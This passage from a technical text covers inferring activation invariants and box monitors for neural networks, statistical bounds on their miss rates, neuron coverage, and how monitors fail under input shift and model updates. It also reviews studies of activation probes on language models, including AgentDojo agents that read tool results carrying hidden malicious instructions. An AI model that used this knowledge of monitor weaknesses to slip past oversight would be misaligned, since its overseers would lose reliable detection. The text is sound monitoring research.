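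Principal components also hide any change in the directions that the user discards. Recording the distance from the vector to the flat partly fixes this. The user should fit the flat on some of the runs and record the ranges on others. If the same 1,000 runs were used for both, a flat of 999 dimensions would fit them perfectly, the recorded distance would always be zero, and every new run would violate it. With 40 components and 30,000 separate runs for the ranges, at most 0.27% of new runs would leave the recorded region. For a box around 4,096 independent neurons, the figure is 12.8%, even with twice as many runs.

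But one distance is less sensitive to a shift along a single direction than a separate range for each direction would be. Suppose each of the 4,056 discarded directions has a variance of 0.01. The squared distance from the flat is then about 40.6, and it normally varies by about 0.9. A shift of ten standard deviations along one discarded direction adds only 1 to the squared distance, so the monitor would probably accept the input. A range recorded along that direction would have excluded the input.

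## How many runs are needed, and what they can support

On average, a box around 40 neurons rejects at most about 0.13% of new inputs after 60,000 runs. But this is an average over all possible recordings, and a user's single recording may produce a box that rejects more. To rely on a likely invariant, the user needs an upper limit on its miss rate, the probability that a new input from the same source violates it. A few thousand runs can show that the miss rate is small, though no finite number can show that it is zero.

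### One candidate fixed in advance

Suppose an engineer writes down a candidate before recording anything, then records n independent runs and finds no violation. If the candidate's miss rate is p, the probability of this result is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

When p is 3/n, this is about 5%. The engineer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs the limit is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%.

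The 95% describes how often the procedure is right. An engineer who makes many such claims will be wrong at most about one time in 20, but this doesn't mean that the claim about a given invariant has a 95% chance of being true. A limit of 0.03% may also allow many violations. For a network that processes a million inputs a day, that is up to 300 a day, and reducing the limit to one a day would take three million runs.

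### Many candidates searched together

Programs like Daikon test millions of candidates on the same runs, so some bad ones may survive by luck. With m candidates, the probability that any candidate with a miss rate above p survives n runs is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, and so at most m times e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives a limit that applies to all the survivors at once:

$$p = \frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n}$$

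If a search tests one candidate for each of the 8,386,560 pairs in a layer of 4,096 neurons, 10,000 runs give a limit of about 0.19%, only six times the limit for a single candidate. Testing one candidate for each of the 11.4 billion triples raises the limit only to 0.26%, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, m.

The number m has to include every candidate the search could have returned, even those the first run refuted. If 12 candidates survive and the user sets m = 12, the formula gives 0.055%, which the data don't support. If the user tries another template after a disappointing result, all of that template's candidates also count toward m.

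A second recording avoids most of this penalty. If 1,000 candidates survive the first 10,000 runs, the user can test just those on 10,000 new runs, with m = 1,000. The limit for candidates that survive both recordings is then about 0.1%.

### Limits fitted to the data

The formula doesn't work for a template such as N ≤ b, where the program takes b from the runs, because b could have had any value and so the number of candidates is infinite. Scenario optimisation, a method from control engineering, deals with this case. It solves an optimisation problem subject to randomly sampled constraints and assesses how often the solution will violate a new constraint from the same source. Fitting a box is such a problem, because the program chooses the 2d limits that make the box as small as possible while keeping every recorded vector inside.

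*Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (2012) gives a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − β, the miss rate is at most

$$\frac{2\left(\ln(1/\beta) + \zeta - 1\right)}{n}$$

where ζ can't exceed the number of fitted quantities, which is 2d for a box. The simple bound follows from a sharper one based on the beta distribution, which *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) describes. For β = 0.05, the two bounds give these limits:

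| Neurons | Runs | Average miss rate, at most | Simple 95% limit | Sharper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60,000 | 0.13% | 0.27% | 0.16% |
| 4,096 | 60,000 | 13.7% | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.82% | 1.64% | 0.83% |

The sharper limits are close to the averages, so an unlucky recording matters little for a box. The number of neurons matters much more. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) also uses learning theory to show that the number of runs needed for a given miss rate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

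These limits hold for any distribution of activations and any dependence between neurons, because a few runs determine the whole box. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) uses the fact that 2d points are enough, one for each side, so the user could delete all the other runs without changing the box. A new run falls outside the box only if it would have helped determine the box had it been included.

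Once the recording exists, the user can get a better estimate by counting the runs whose removal would shrink the box, since each of those would be outside a box built from all the others. If neurons are strongly correlated, one run may set hundreds of limits. For example, if 900 of 60,000 runs set all 8,192 limits of a layer with 4,096 neurons, the estimated miss rate is 1.5%, compared with 13.7% in the table.

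### Independent runs from the right source

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent samples from one source, as *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) makes explicit for scenario optimisation. In the small network with two inputs, "at least one of N21 and N22 is on" fails for about 28% of input directions. Five inputs in random directions would all miss the violations only 19% of the time, and ten only 4% of the time. But the five inputs in the example all have x1 ≥ 0, and more inputs chosen the same way would never have found the largest region of violations.

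For language models, each prompt counts as one run, even though it produces a hidden vector for every token. The tokens of one prompt share a topic, a language and a writer, and attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. If an invariant fails only on Portuguese legal documents, 500 tokens of an English recipe provide hardly more evidence than one token. A recording of 20 prompts of 500 tokens each has 10,000 hidden vectors but only 20 independent prompts, so the 95% limit on the share of prompts that contain a violation is about 14%. Counting each token as a run would give a limit of 0.03% by the rule of three, which is far too low.

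Extra tokens add even less support for some claims. Massive activations, for example, often occur only at the first token, in which case a 500-token prompt provides only one test of a claim about them.

The safe method is to count prompts and treat a prompt as a violation if any of its tokens breaks the invariant. A user who wants a miss rate per token can pick one token at random from each prompt. Even prompts may not be independent if they share a template, and neighbouring video frames raise the same problem for image networks.

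### Daikon's filter for accidents

To guard against accidental invariants, Daikon estimates the probability that each surviving candidate would hold by chance, using a separate rule for each template. By default, it prints a candidate only if this probability is below 1%. For a < b, Daikon treats each sample as a coin toss, so the probability that all n samples satisfy the ordering by chance is 1/2ⁿ. This is 12.5% for three samples and 0.8% for seven, so Daikon would print the ordering after seven samples but not after three.

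This rule is reasonable for a procedure with a dozen variables but not for a layer with thousands of neurons, because the 1% applies to each candidate separately. Among 4,096 unrelated neurons with the same distribution, about 131,000 accidental orderings would hold in all seven runs and pass the filter.

A candidate can also pass the filter and have a high miss rate. An ordering that fails on 10% of inputs has a 48% chance of holding in all seven runs. The filter tests whether either order of the variables is equally likely, which isn't true of most pairs of neurons with different average activations. Claiming a low miss rate requires the limits above, and the limit for seven runs is 35%.

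More runs normally eliminate invariants, but because of the filter they can also make Daikon print new ones, which can confuse users. A candidate that held all along may not have had enough samples to pass the filter until the extra runs.

### Held-out tests

Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, examined how well additional runs identify false invariants in ordinary programs. They ran a random 10% of each project's tests in eight C# projects, which had 7,272 tests in total, and repeated this 100 times. They inferred invariants from each recording and checked them against the others. An invariant counted as valid only if it held in every recording of the method. Suppose a function returns the absolute value of a number, and 5 of 25 recordings never gave it zero. The inferred invariant that the result is at least 1 holds in those five recordings but fails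 in the other 20, so it counts as invalid.

Experienced programmers also labeled 499 of Daikon's invariants by reading the code. They judged 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant to the method in question.

Among the simpler invariants that the automatic procedure covered, every one that the programmers considered valid had also passed the held-out tests, but so had nearly 30% of those they considered invalid. For example, Daikon inferred that a counter is always zero when a certain method starts, because the tests called the method only once for each counter. Held-out tests from the same collection have the same gap, so they can't reveal the mistake. The automatic procedure could therefore reject invariants that held by accident in a small sample of the tests, but not those that held by accident in the whole collection.

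Hellendoorn and colleagues used the automatic labels to train a neural network that predicts from a method's source code whether an invariant is valid. When they gave it one valid and one invalid invariant from the hand-labelled set, it ranked the valid one higher 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that couldn't see the method. The code evidently contained information that the runs lacked. For neural network activations, the weights play the role of the code, and only a solver or a derivation can use them.

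### The chance of a new pattern

On/off patterns allow a different estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s and Good later published. If f₁ is the number of patterns that occurred exactly once in n runs, the probability that the next run produces a new pattern is approximately

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can see why by removing one run at random and treating it as the next run. Its pattern is absent from the other runs exactly when that pattern occurred once in the full recording.

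In the small network, the five runs produce three patterns in the first layer. "On, off" and "on, on" occur twice each, and "off, on" occurs once, so the estimated share of input directions with unseen patterns is 1/5, or 20%. The only missing pattern, "off, off", covers 25% of directions. For all four neurons together, one pattern occurs twice and three occur once, so the estimate is 60%, but the unseen patterns cover 28% of directions. Five runs are far too few for a precise estimate, and these five weren't a random sample.

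With more runs, the estimate becomes useful. Suppose that 10,000 runs through a layer of 40 neurons produce 6,500 different patterns, and 5,000 of these occur only once. The next input has about a 50% chance of producing a new pattern. A Boolean monitor that stores the patterns and accepts only exact matches would therefore reject about half of all normal inputs. If 300 patterns had occurred only once, it would reject about 3%.

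The chance that a new input produces a new pattern also limits the miss rate of every on/off invariant of the layer. A likely invariant holds for all the recorded patterns, so only a new pattern can violate it. If the chance of a new pattern is 3%, all the likely on/off invariants together fail on at most about 3% of new inputs, however many candidates the user searched. For a layer where half of new inputs produce new patterns, this limit is too loose to be useful, and the logarithmic formula gives a much better one.

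### When the boxes stop growing

Henzinger and colleagues call a box monitor converged once no further input of a known class would enlarge its boxes. By definition, each box of a converged monitor contains the hidden vector of every correctly classified input of its class, so a warning means that the input doesn't belong to the class that the network predicted.

To simulate convergence, they added the test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes, then ran the monitor on the test set. The false warnings disappeared, but this isn't evidence that the boxes had converged, because a monitor never rejects an input used to build it. The monitor also usually detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before, which is more informative. Apparently, the known-class images that had been outside the boxes were close enough to them that including these images didn't let many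 unfamiliar ones in.

A finite sample can't show that the boxes have converged. If 10,000 new inputs leave them unchanged, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.03% on the chance that the next input enlarges them.

For neurons with continuous activations, the limits of the box probably never converge. When the recording doubles from n runs to 2n, the new runs move the 2d limits about 2d ln 2 times on average. For 40 neurons this is about 55 times, whether the recording grows from 1,000 runs to 2,000 or from a million to two million, although the steps may become tiny. The lower limits of ReLU neurons are an exception, since they can't go below zero. In practice, adding a small margin around the box is more useful than waiting for convergence, and the user can measure the miss rate of the enlarged box on new runs.

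### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a test collection by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. This doesn't work for neural networks, where a single input executes nearly all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of neurons whose activation exceeds } t \text{ on at least one input in } T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

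*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, which counts the statements that at least one test executes. DeepXplore's evidence that neuron coverage measures thoroughness is that it varies with the inputs and the network. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

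If a neuron was never on in the recording, every invariant that starts with "if this neuron is on" holds only because no run tested it. Low coverage is therefore a useful warning that some invariants may be untested.

High neuron coverage is much less informative. In the small network, (1, 0) turns on N11, N12 and N21, and (0, 1) turns on N22, so these two inputs reach 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. But after both runs, "N12 always equals 1" and "at least one of N21 and N22 is on" are still likely invariants. Neuron coverage measures each neuron separately, but many false invariants fail only for particular combinations or values.

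A finer measure, *k*-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's recorded range into k parts and counts how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also defines neuron boundary coverage, which counts how many of the recorded limits the tests cross. Each crossing violates a likely invariant, so this measure gives the share of recorded bounds that the tests refute. Another measure applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. One version, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), checks whether a change in the sign of the first neuron independently affects the sign of the second. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that calculates six coverage measures.

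Higher coverage probably doesn't mean a better network or a better test. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the negative finding stated in its title. Coverage also doesn't give a miss rate. A test set of ten inputs can have the same coverage as one of a million, but the rule of three gives very different bounds on the miss rate for the two sets.

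Coverage is harder to apply to language models, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use on transformers as still largely unexplored. Under the classic definition, a neuron is covered if any of its outputs reaches the threshold. A transformer neuron has a separate output for each token, so a long text has many more chances to cover the neuron than a short one, even if the long text is repetitive. A single threshold for the whole hidden vector would also make little sense, because a massive activation can be more than 10,000 times as large as a typical one.

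### Searching for violations

Random runs are a slow way to find rare violations. If a candidate's miss rate is one in a million, the user needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. A search that uses the network's weights can be much faster. For example, the weights imply that N11 grows fastest when x1 increases and x2 decreases by the same amount. One step from (1, −1) to (2, −2) raises N11 to 4, which violates "N11 is at most 2".

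For larger networks, gradients provide this direction automatically. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree, and it also tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has covered. TensorFuzz (2018) adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, an established method for testing ordinary programs that changes inputs at random, keeps those that reach new code, and changes them further. Neither method needs a formula for the invariant's failure, but a user who has a candidate invariant can search directly for inputs that violate it.

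The user can then improve the inference by adding each violation to the recorded runs, inferring the invariants again and searching for violations of the new invariants. In the small network, adding (−1, 0) removes "at least one of N21 and N22 is on", while "N21 and N22 are never both on" remains after every round.

A search for violations and a random sample of inputs support different conclusions. One violation refutes the claim that an invariant holds for all inputs, but it doesn't show how often normal inputs violate the invariant. The input that a search finds may be a meaningless image that no camera would produce. If the invariant is used to detect unusual inputs, it might even be better for searches to find violations easily, provided that normal inputs don't cause any.

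A search that finds no violation is also hard to interpret. Its inputs aren't independent samples, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and a million failed steps of one search don't count as a million runs without a violation. A better search might still find one. The attack on NIC, for example, worked only after Ma and colleagues removed a limit on one constant.

### Extrapolating to rare violations

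*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers another approach for events too rare to appear in a test. For each query in an evaluation set, it uses the probability that the model produces some unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than whether the behaviour occurred, since a query with a probability of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, even if neither produced it in the test. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows, and uses it to extrapolate from a feasible test to the risk over billions of queries in real use.

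One could do the same for an activation's upper bound. Suppose one run in 1,000 exceeds 8, one in 10,000 exceeds 9.15, and the largest values follow an exponential tail. Each tenfold drop in frequency then raises the threshold by 1.15, so about one run in a million should exceed 11.45. This estimate is much more useful than the maximum recorded over 10,000 runs, because it indicates how large a margin the user needs for a given miss rate.

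The method depends on rare values arising in the same way as the largest recorded ones, and massive activations do not meet this condition. If somebody recorded LLaMA2-7B only at ordinary words in the middle of a text, no reasonable extrapolation would predict the enormous values at the first token, because they come from a different mechanism that is absent from the recording.

The paper acknowledges a similar assumption, that the evaluation set represents the tail and that future queries resemble earlier ones. It suggests collecting queries from previous use or a small trial, and updating the forecast during deployment. It also discusses using optimisation to search for the rare behaviour. The two approaches make different assumptions about which test cases represent real use, so a developer can reasonably use both.

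### What a proof adds

A proof removes the miss rate for the inputs it covers, and the recorded runs can still determine which inputs those are. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a method in which the engineer records the range of each neuron at one layer and adds a small margin. These widened ranges form a box, and a solver tries to prove that no vector in it leads to an unsafe output. The solver needs to consider only the later layers, which is much easier than starting from an image with thousands of pixels. During operation, a monitor checks that each new hidden vector is inside the box, where the proof applies.

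In the small network, the box for class 1 has N11 between 1 and 2 and N12 between 0 and 1. In this box, 0.5 N11 − 0.2 N12 is at least 0.3, so N21 is always on, and −0.5 N11 + 0.1 N12 is at most −0.4, so N22 is always off. The network therefore predicts class 1 for every vector in the box, so including the empty corner (2, 1) does not change the prediction.

The box for class 2, with N11 between 0 and 1 and N12 between 1 and 7, fails the same test because it contains (1, 1), for which the network predicts class 1. Here the input (1, 0) produces that vector, but in a larger network the solver may return a hidden vector that no input can produce. The engineer would then have to exclude that vector with a tighter shape or more boxes before the proof could succeed.

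With 40 neurons and 60,000 runs, the sharper bound gives 95% confidence that at least 99.84% of new inputs from the same source fall inside the box. The proof covers all of these, and the monitor identifies the rest. An unrepresentative set of runs can make the proof apply to fewer inputs, but it can't make the proof wrong.

The runs also determine which statements anybody tries to prove. Suppose that the inputs of the small network can be anywhere between −4 and 4. N11 is at most 2 in the five recorded runs, so a program that copies its bounds from them would propose 2 as the upper bound, which a solver would refute. The program would not propose the true upper bound, which is 8. A solver could find it by maximising N11 directly, but only if somebody set it that problem. Similarly, templates with at most three neurons cannot express a true relation among four, and Daikon's filter may remove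 a true candidate that had too few samples.

Exact recordings never refute a true candidate, so sampling can err only by letting false candidates through. The solver can still reject these, but it never checks true properties that no template expresses.

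## What happens when the inputs or the model change

All the limits on the miss rate assume that new runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. If a camera lens gets dirty or a developer retrains the network, new runs may be systematically more extreme than the recorded ones, and the limits no longer apply.

Even a moderate shift in activations can make a box reject many more runs. Suppose 40 independent neurons follow normal distributions, and a box fitted to 60,000 runs has limits about 4.15 standard deviations from each neuron's mean. The box rejects 0.13% of new runs. If every neuron's mean rises by one standard deviation, it rejects 3.2%, and if the means rise by two, it rejects 47%. With 4,096 neurons, a rise of one standard deviation increases the rejection rate from 12.8% to about 96%.

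The limits weaken more gradually if only some of the inputs change. If 95% still come from the old source, the miss rate can't rise by more than five percentage points, whatever the other 5% contain. This doesn't help when the change affects every input, as a dirty lens does.

### Three kinds of change

A network may receive new kinds of input, such as photographs of an animal that none of its classes covers. Ordinary corruption such as noise, fog or different lighting may change how inputs look without changing the right answer. The model itself may also change through fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) or replacement with a new version.

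Which invariants survive depends mainly on why they held in the first place:

| Why the invariant held | New or corrupted inputs | Changed weights | Changed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture forces it | Survives | Survives | Survives if the component remains |
| Someone proved it from the weights | Survives within the stated set of inputs | Needs a new proof | Needs a new proof |
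| No recorded run contradicted it | May fail | May fail | May no longer refer to anything |

LayerNorm's normalised values sum to zero before the gain and bias are applied, whatever the model's weights are. Fine-tuning can change the gain and bias, however, and a check on the layer's output must then use new coefficients. The check may also need a wider tolerance after quantisation, which adds rounding errors.

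A proof can also still hold after a small change to the weights. In the small network, N21 and N22 are never both on because adding their two conditions gives −0.1 N12 > 0, which is impossible. If an update changes N12's weight in N22 from 0.1 to e, the sum becomes (e − 0.2) N12 > 0, which is still impossible as long as e is at most 0.2. The proof therefore still holds if 0.1 is rounded to 0.125. If e is 0.3, the input (1.5, 0.5) turns both neurons on, each with a value of 0.1.

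If an invariant has only been observed, whether it still holds after the inputs or the model change depends on the mechanism behind it, which the recorded activations don't show. For example, massive activations stay nearly constant across many texts, but a retrained model may not have them.

### Four combinations of invariant and output

A broken invariant and a wrong output are different events, and either can occur without the other. To see this in the small network, suppose that the right class is 1 when x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, and 2 everywhere else. All five recorded predictions are then right. The box for class 1 requires N11 to be between 1 and 2 and N12 to be between 0 and 1. The network predicts class 1 for each of these inputs:

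| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant holds | (1.5, −0.5), with hidden vector (2, 1) | (−1, −2), with hidden vector (1, 0) |
| Invariant broken | (3, 0), with hidden vector (3, 3) | (−2, −5), with hidden vector (3, 0) |

The dangerous input is (−1, −2), because it produces the same hidden vector as the recorded input (0, −1), whose correct class is 1. The first layer discards the difference between these inputs, so no invariant of that layer or the next can separate them. A range check on the input would have raised a warning, because no recorded input had a negative x1.

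Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show the same mismatch between familiar inputs and right answers in image classification. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by three increasing amounts, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The classifier still recognised one cat at the highest brightness but misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph. A monitor that perfectly detected and rejected images at the first level of brightening would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

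A network cannot correctly classify an input from a class it was not trained on, so every warning about such an input is useful. This favours box monitors in tests that leave some classes out of training, such as those of Henzinger and colleagues. Corrupted inputs are a harder test because the network still classifies many of them correctly.

Guérin and colleagues argue that users should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions. They tested six monitors, including boxes, on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks each. They concluded that excellent detection of unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and doesn't show which monitor catches errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and notes that even the training data usually contains images the network misclassifies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical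 Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to aircraft landing, also treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

This standard is right for the final system, but a monitor can't apply it directly during use. As Cheng and colleagues note, nobody supplies the right answer then, so the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence. This evidence can come from the network's internal values, a second sensor, physical laws or consistency between successive images. A second sensor might catch an input like (−1, −2), where the hidden layer contains no evidence of the error.

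Range checks can also fail to detect missing features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes inputs that look valid and give a confident output even though the internal features that the output normally relies on are absent. If a ReLU neuron was off in even one recorded run, its lower bound is zero, so a range check can't detect when the neuron is wrongly off. An invariant such as "at least one of these runway neurons is on" could detect the problem, but someone would first have to identify the relevant neurons.

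### A benchmark of monitors under shift

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, compared a box monitor with one that tries to reconstruct the input and one based on the network's confidence. They used 79 datasets that mixed familiar images with new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changes such as snow and rotation, or adversarial inputs. Their main score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. The box monitor's scores included these:

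| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | 0.23 |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | German traffic signs | 0.11 |
| German traffic signs | The same signs rotated, in heavy snow, in heavy fog | 0.09, 0.01, 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs rotated, in heavy snow, in heavy fog | 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 |

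The boxes were slightly useful for new classes and almost useless for corrupted inputs. The reconstruction monitor did much better in a few cases. It scored 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow, for example, but −0.28 for the same signs in fog. Across all the datasets, Ferreira and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three monitors.

Their zeros for snow and fog on CIFAR-10 seem to come from a box monitor that accepted every image. They conclude that it rejected every image, since they report a false-alarm rate of 100%, but their other figures fit that explanation less well. Well over 80% of the images in these tests were corrupted, so if the monitor had rejected everything, more than 80% of its warnings would have been right. The reported share is 14%, close to the share of unaltered images. The calculation therefore seems to have counted the unaltered images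 as the ones to detect, in which case the monitor accepted everything. One would also expect this from their boxes, which they drew around a two-dimensional projection of a layer with 128 neurons.

Under either explanation, the monitor couldn't distinguish the images, but a monitor that rejects everything makes the system unusable, while one that accepts everything provides no protection. The test is weak evidence against boxes around all the neurons in a layer, because the projection may have removed the differences that snow and fog caused.

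Ferreira and colleagues scored the classifier's answers on only familiar images, with and without the monitor. Adding the box monitor reduced the score from 0.96 to 0.64 for traffic signs and from 0.74 to 0.61 for CIFAR-10, so it made the results substantially worse even when nothing had changed.

### Failure warnings in a robot

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied whether OpenVLA's activations can be used to predict its failures. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts in each condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the number of successful attempts from 57 to 17.

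Their monitor is a linear classifier, often called a probe, not an inferred invariant. They trained it on labelled failures to recognise the activations that come shortly before a failure. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random step shortly before a failure higher than a random other step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

On failed attempts with the black rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. When Mahato and Ren applied it without retraining to failed attempts with a shifted camera image, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The 0.972 is probably too high even for the black rectangle, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren also changed the colours in 100 attempts, and none failed. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images, so it is poor evidence that the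 robot tolerates colour changes.

Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold so that 5% of scores in unaltered runs exceeded it. At that threshold, the best probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered run. Some of those runs failed, but that can't explain an average of more than three warnings per run. Inferred invariants have the same problem because a robot checks them at every step. If a bound fails on 0.13% of steps and a run has 300 independent steps, about a third of normal runs will break it at least once.

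### Moving a threshold to new data

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) directly tested whether thresholds keep their false-alarm rate on new data. The monitors were again trained probes on language models, but their thresholds came from ranked scores, as the limits of a range do.

The clearest failure came when the user tasks changed within a single benchmark, AgentDojo, in which language-model agents read tool results that contain hidden malicious instructions. To keep false alarms below 10%, Gao chose the threshold using the fifth-highest score among 100 safe cases. On 75 safe cases with different user tasks, the main activation monitor raised 14 false alarms (18.7%), and a version that also used the text raised 15 (20%). If these cases had come from the same source as the first 100, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

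A stricter threshold, set at the second-highest score, eliminated the false alarms in the test but detected only 2 of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour, while the looser threshold detected 20. Raising an upper bound after it causes false alarms can likewise reduce detections along with the false alarms.

The activation monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the intended 10% in two other settings, one where the probes predicted refusals and one where they recognised high-stakes requests. In the fourth, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases and declined to set a threshold. Limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such cases, about the number the rule of three gives.

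These settings separate three equally important requirements for an inferred bound. The user needs enough runs to support it, unsafe activations have to fall outside it, and normal activations have to stay within it after deployment. Collecting more runs from the old source helps only with the first requirement.

### After an update to the model

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models. The study covered twelve updates and compared 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample.

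| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% |
| LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the weights | 43% |
| QLoRA, which does the same to a quantised model | 54% |

Duan attributes the difference to quantisation being designed to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning can change its internal values freely. The information usually remained in the activations, since new probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with AUROC falling by about 8 to 10 percentage points after one model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

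These results probably understate the damage to inferred bounds. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an update raises every score by the same amount, but that shift can make a bound fail. Even quantisation, which rarely harmed the probes, could push many activations slightly past their recorded limits, so a user should measure the miss rate again after any update.

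Bounds are easier to repair than probes in one respect, because they need no labels. The user can run the same inputs through the new model and infer the ranges again. Duan also repaired the probes without labels, by running unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair. A user could also check the old bounds on the mapped activations, but errors in the map would add to the miss rate, so inferring new bounds is usually simpler.

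Another option is to choose quantities that change less. *Relative Representations* describes activations relative to those of fixed reference inputs, called anchors. In every setting for Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning reduced the performance of probes on one version of this description by less than 5 percentage points on average. An update that rotates all the hidden vectors together can change every neuron's range, but it doesn't change the angles between the vectors. Bounds on these angles might therefore hold for longer than bounds on individual neurons, but the study tested only probes.

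### Widening the bounds

When a monitor starts to reject normal inputs, the obvious remedy is to widen its bounds. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, do this during use with the help of a person who supplies the right label after each warning. Their monitor replaces the box's yes-or-no answer with a distance:

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

Here p is the new hidden vector, c is the centre of a cluster of recorded vectors, and rᵢ is the radius of the box around the cluster in dimension i. The monitor initially warns when the distance exceeds 1. If too many warnings turn out to be wrong, it recalculates the centres and raises the threshold d* for the class:

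$$d^* \leftarrow d^* + (d - d^*)\,\frac{s^*}{s}$$

where s is the number of examples collected for the class and s* is a constant. If s* is 300 and s is 6,000, a false warning at distance 1.4 raises a threshold of 1 only to 1.02. One unusual input therefore has little influence on a class with many examples.

Lukina and colleagues tested this on networks that initially knew about half of the classes. The system also retrained the network once it had enough labelled examples of a new class. These are the shares of warnings that were right:

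| Images | Adaptive distance | Static boxes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% |
| German traffic signs | 67% | 70% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 81% | 71% |

This is a clear improvement on four of the five datasets, but the measure does not count unfamiliar inputs that caused no warning. On the letters and digits, the system learned all 47 classes with static boxes but at most 42 with the adaptive monitor. The tests also introduced only new classes, not corruption, and assumed that a person could always give the right label immediately.

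Widening a box can make the monitor accept wrong predictions as well as the inputs the user wanted to include. In the small network, a user might enlarge the class 1 box to accept the input (3, 0), which the network classifies correctly and whose hidden vector is (3, 3). Any single box that contains this vector and the recorded ones also contains (3, 0), the hidden vector of the input (−2, −5), so the monitor would now accept the network's wrong prediction for that input.

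### More varied runs or separate contexts

Recording more varied inputs from the start is better justified than widening the limits, because the new limits come from situations the system will actually meet. But developers can't record conditions they haven't thought of. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers often define a system's intended conditions only implicitly, through the data they happened to collect.

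Combining varied runs in one box also makes the box less informative. If a neuron stays between 0 and 1 by day and between 8 and 9 at night, the combined range is 0 to 9. The monitor would accept a value of 5, which occurred in neither condition.

Separate ranges for day and night avoid this if the system knows which one applies, but each range is then based on fewer runs. With 60,000 runs and 40 neurons, splitting the runs equally between ten contexts raises the limit on the average miss rate in each context from 0.13% to 1.3%. It therefore makes sense to split only by a few conditions that have a large effect, such as a token's position for massive activations.

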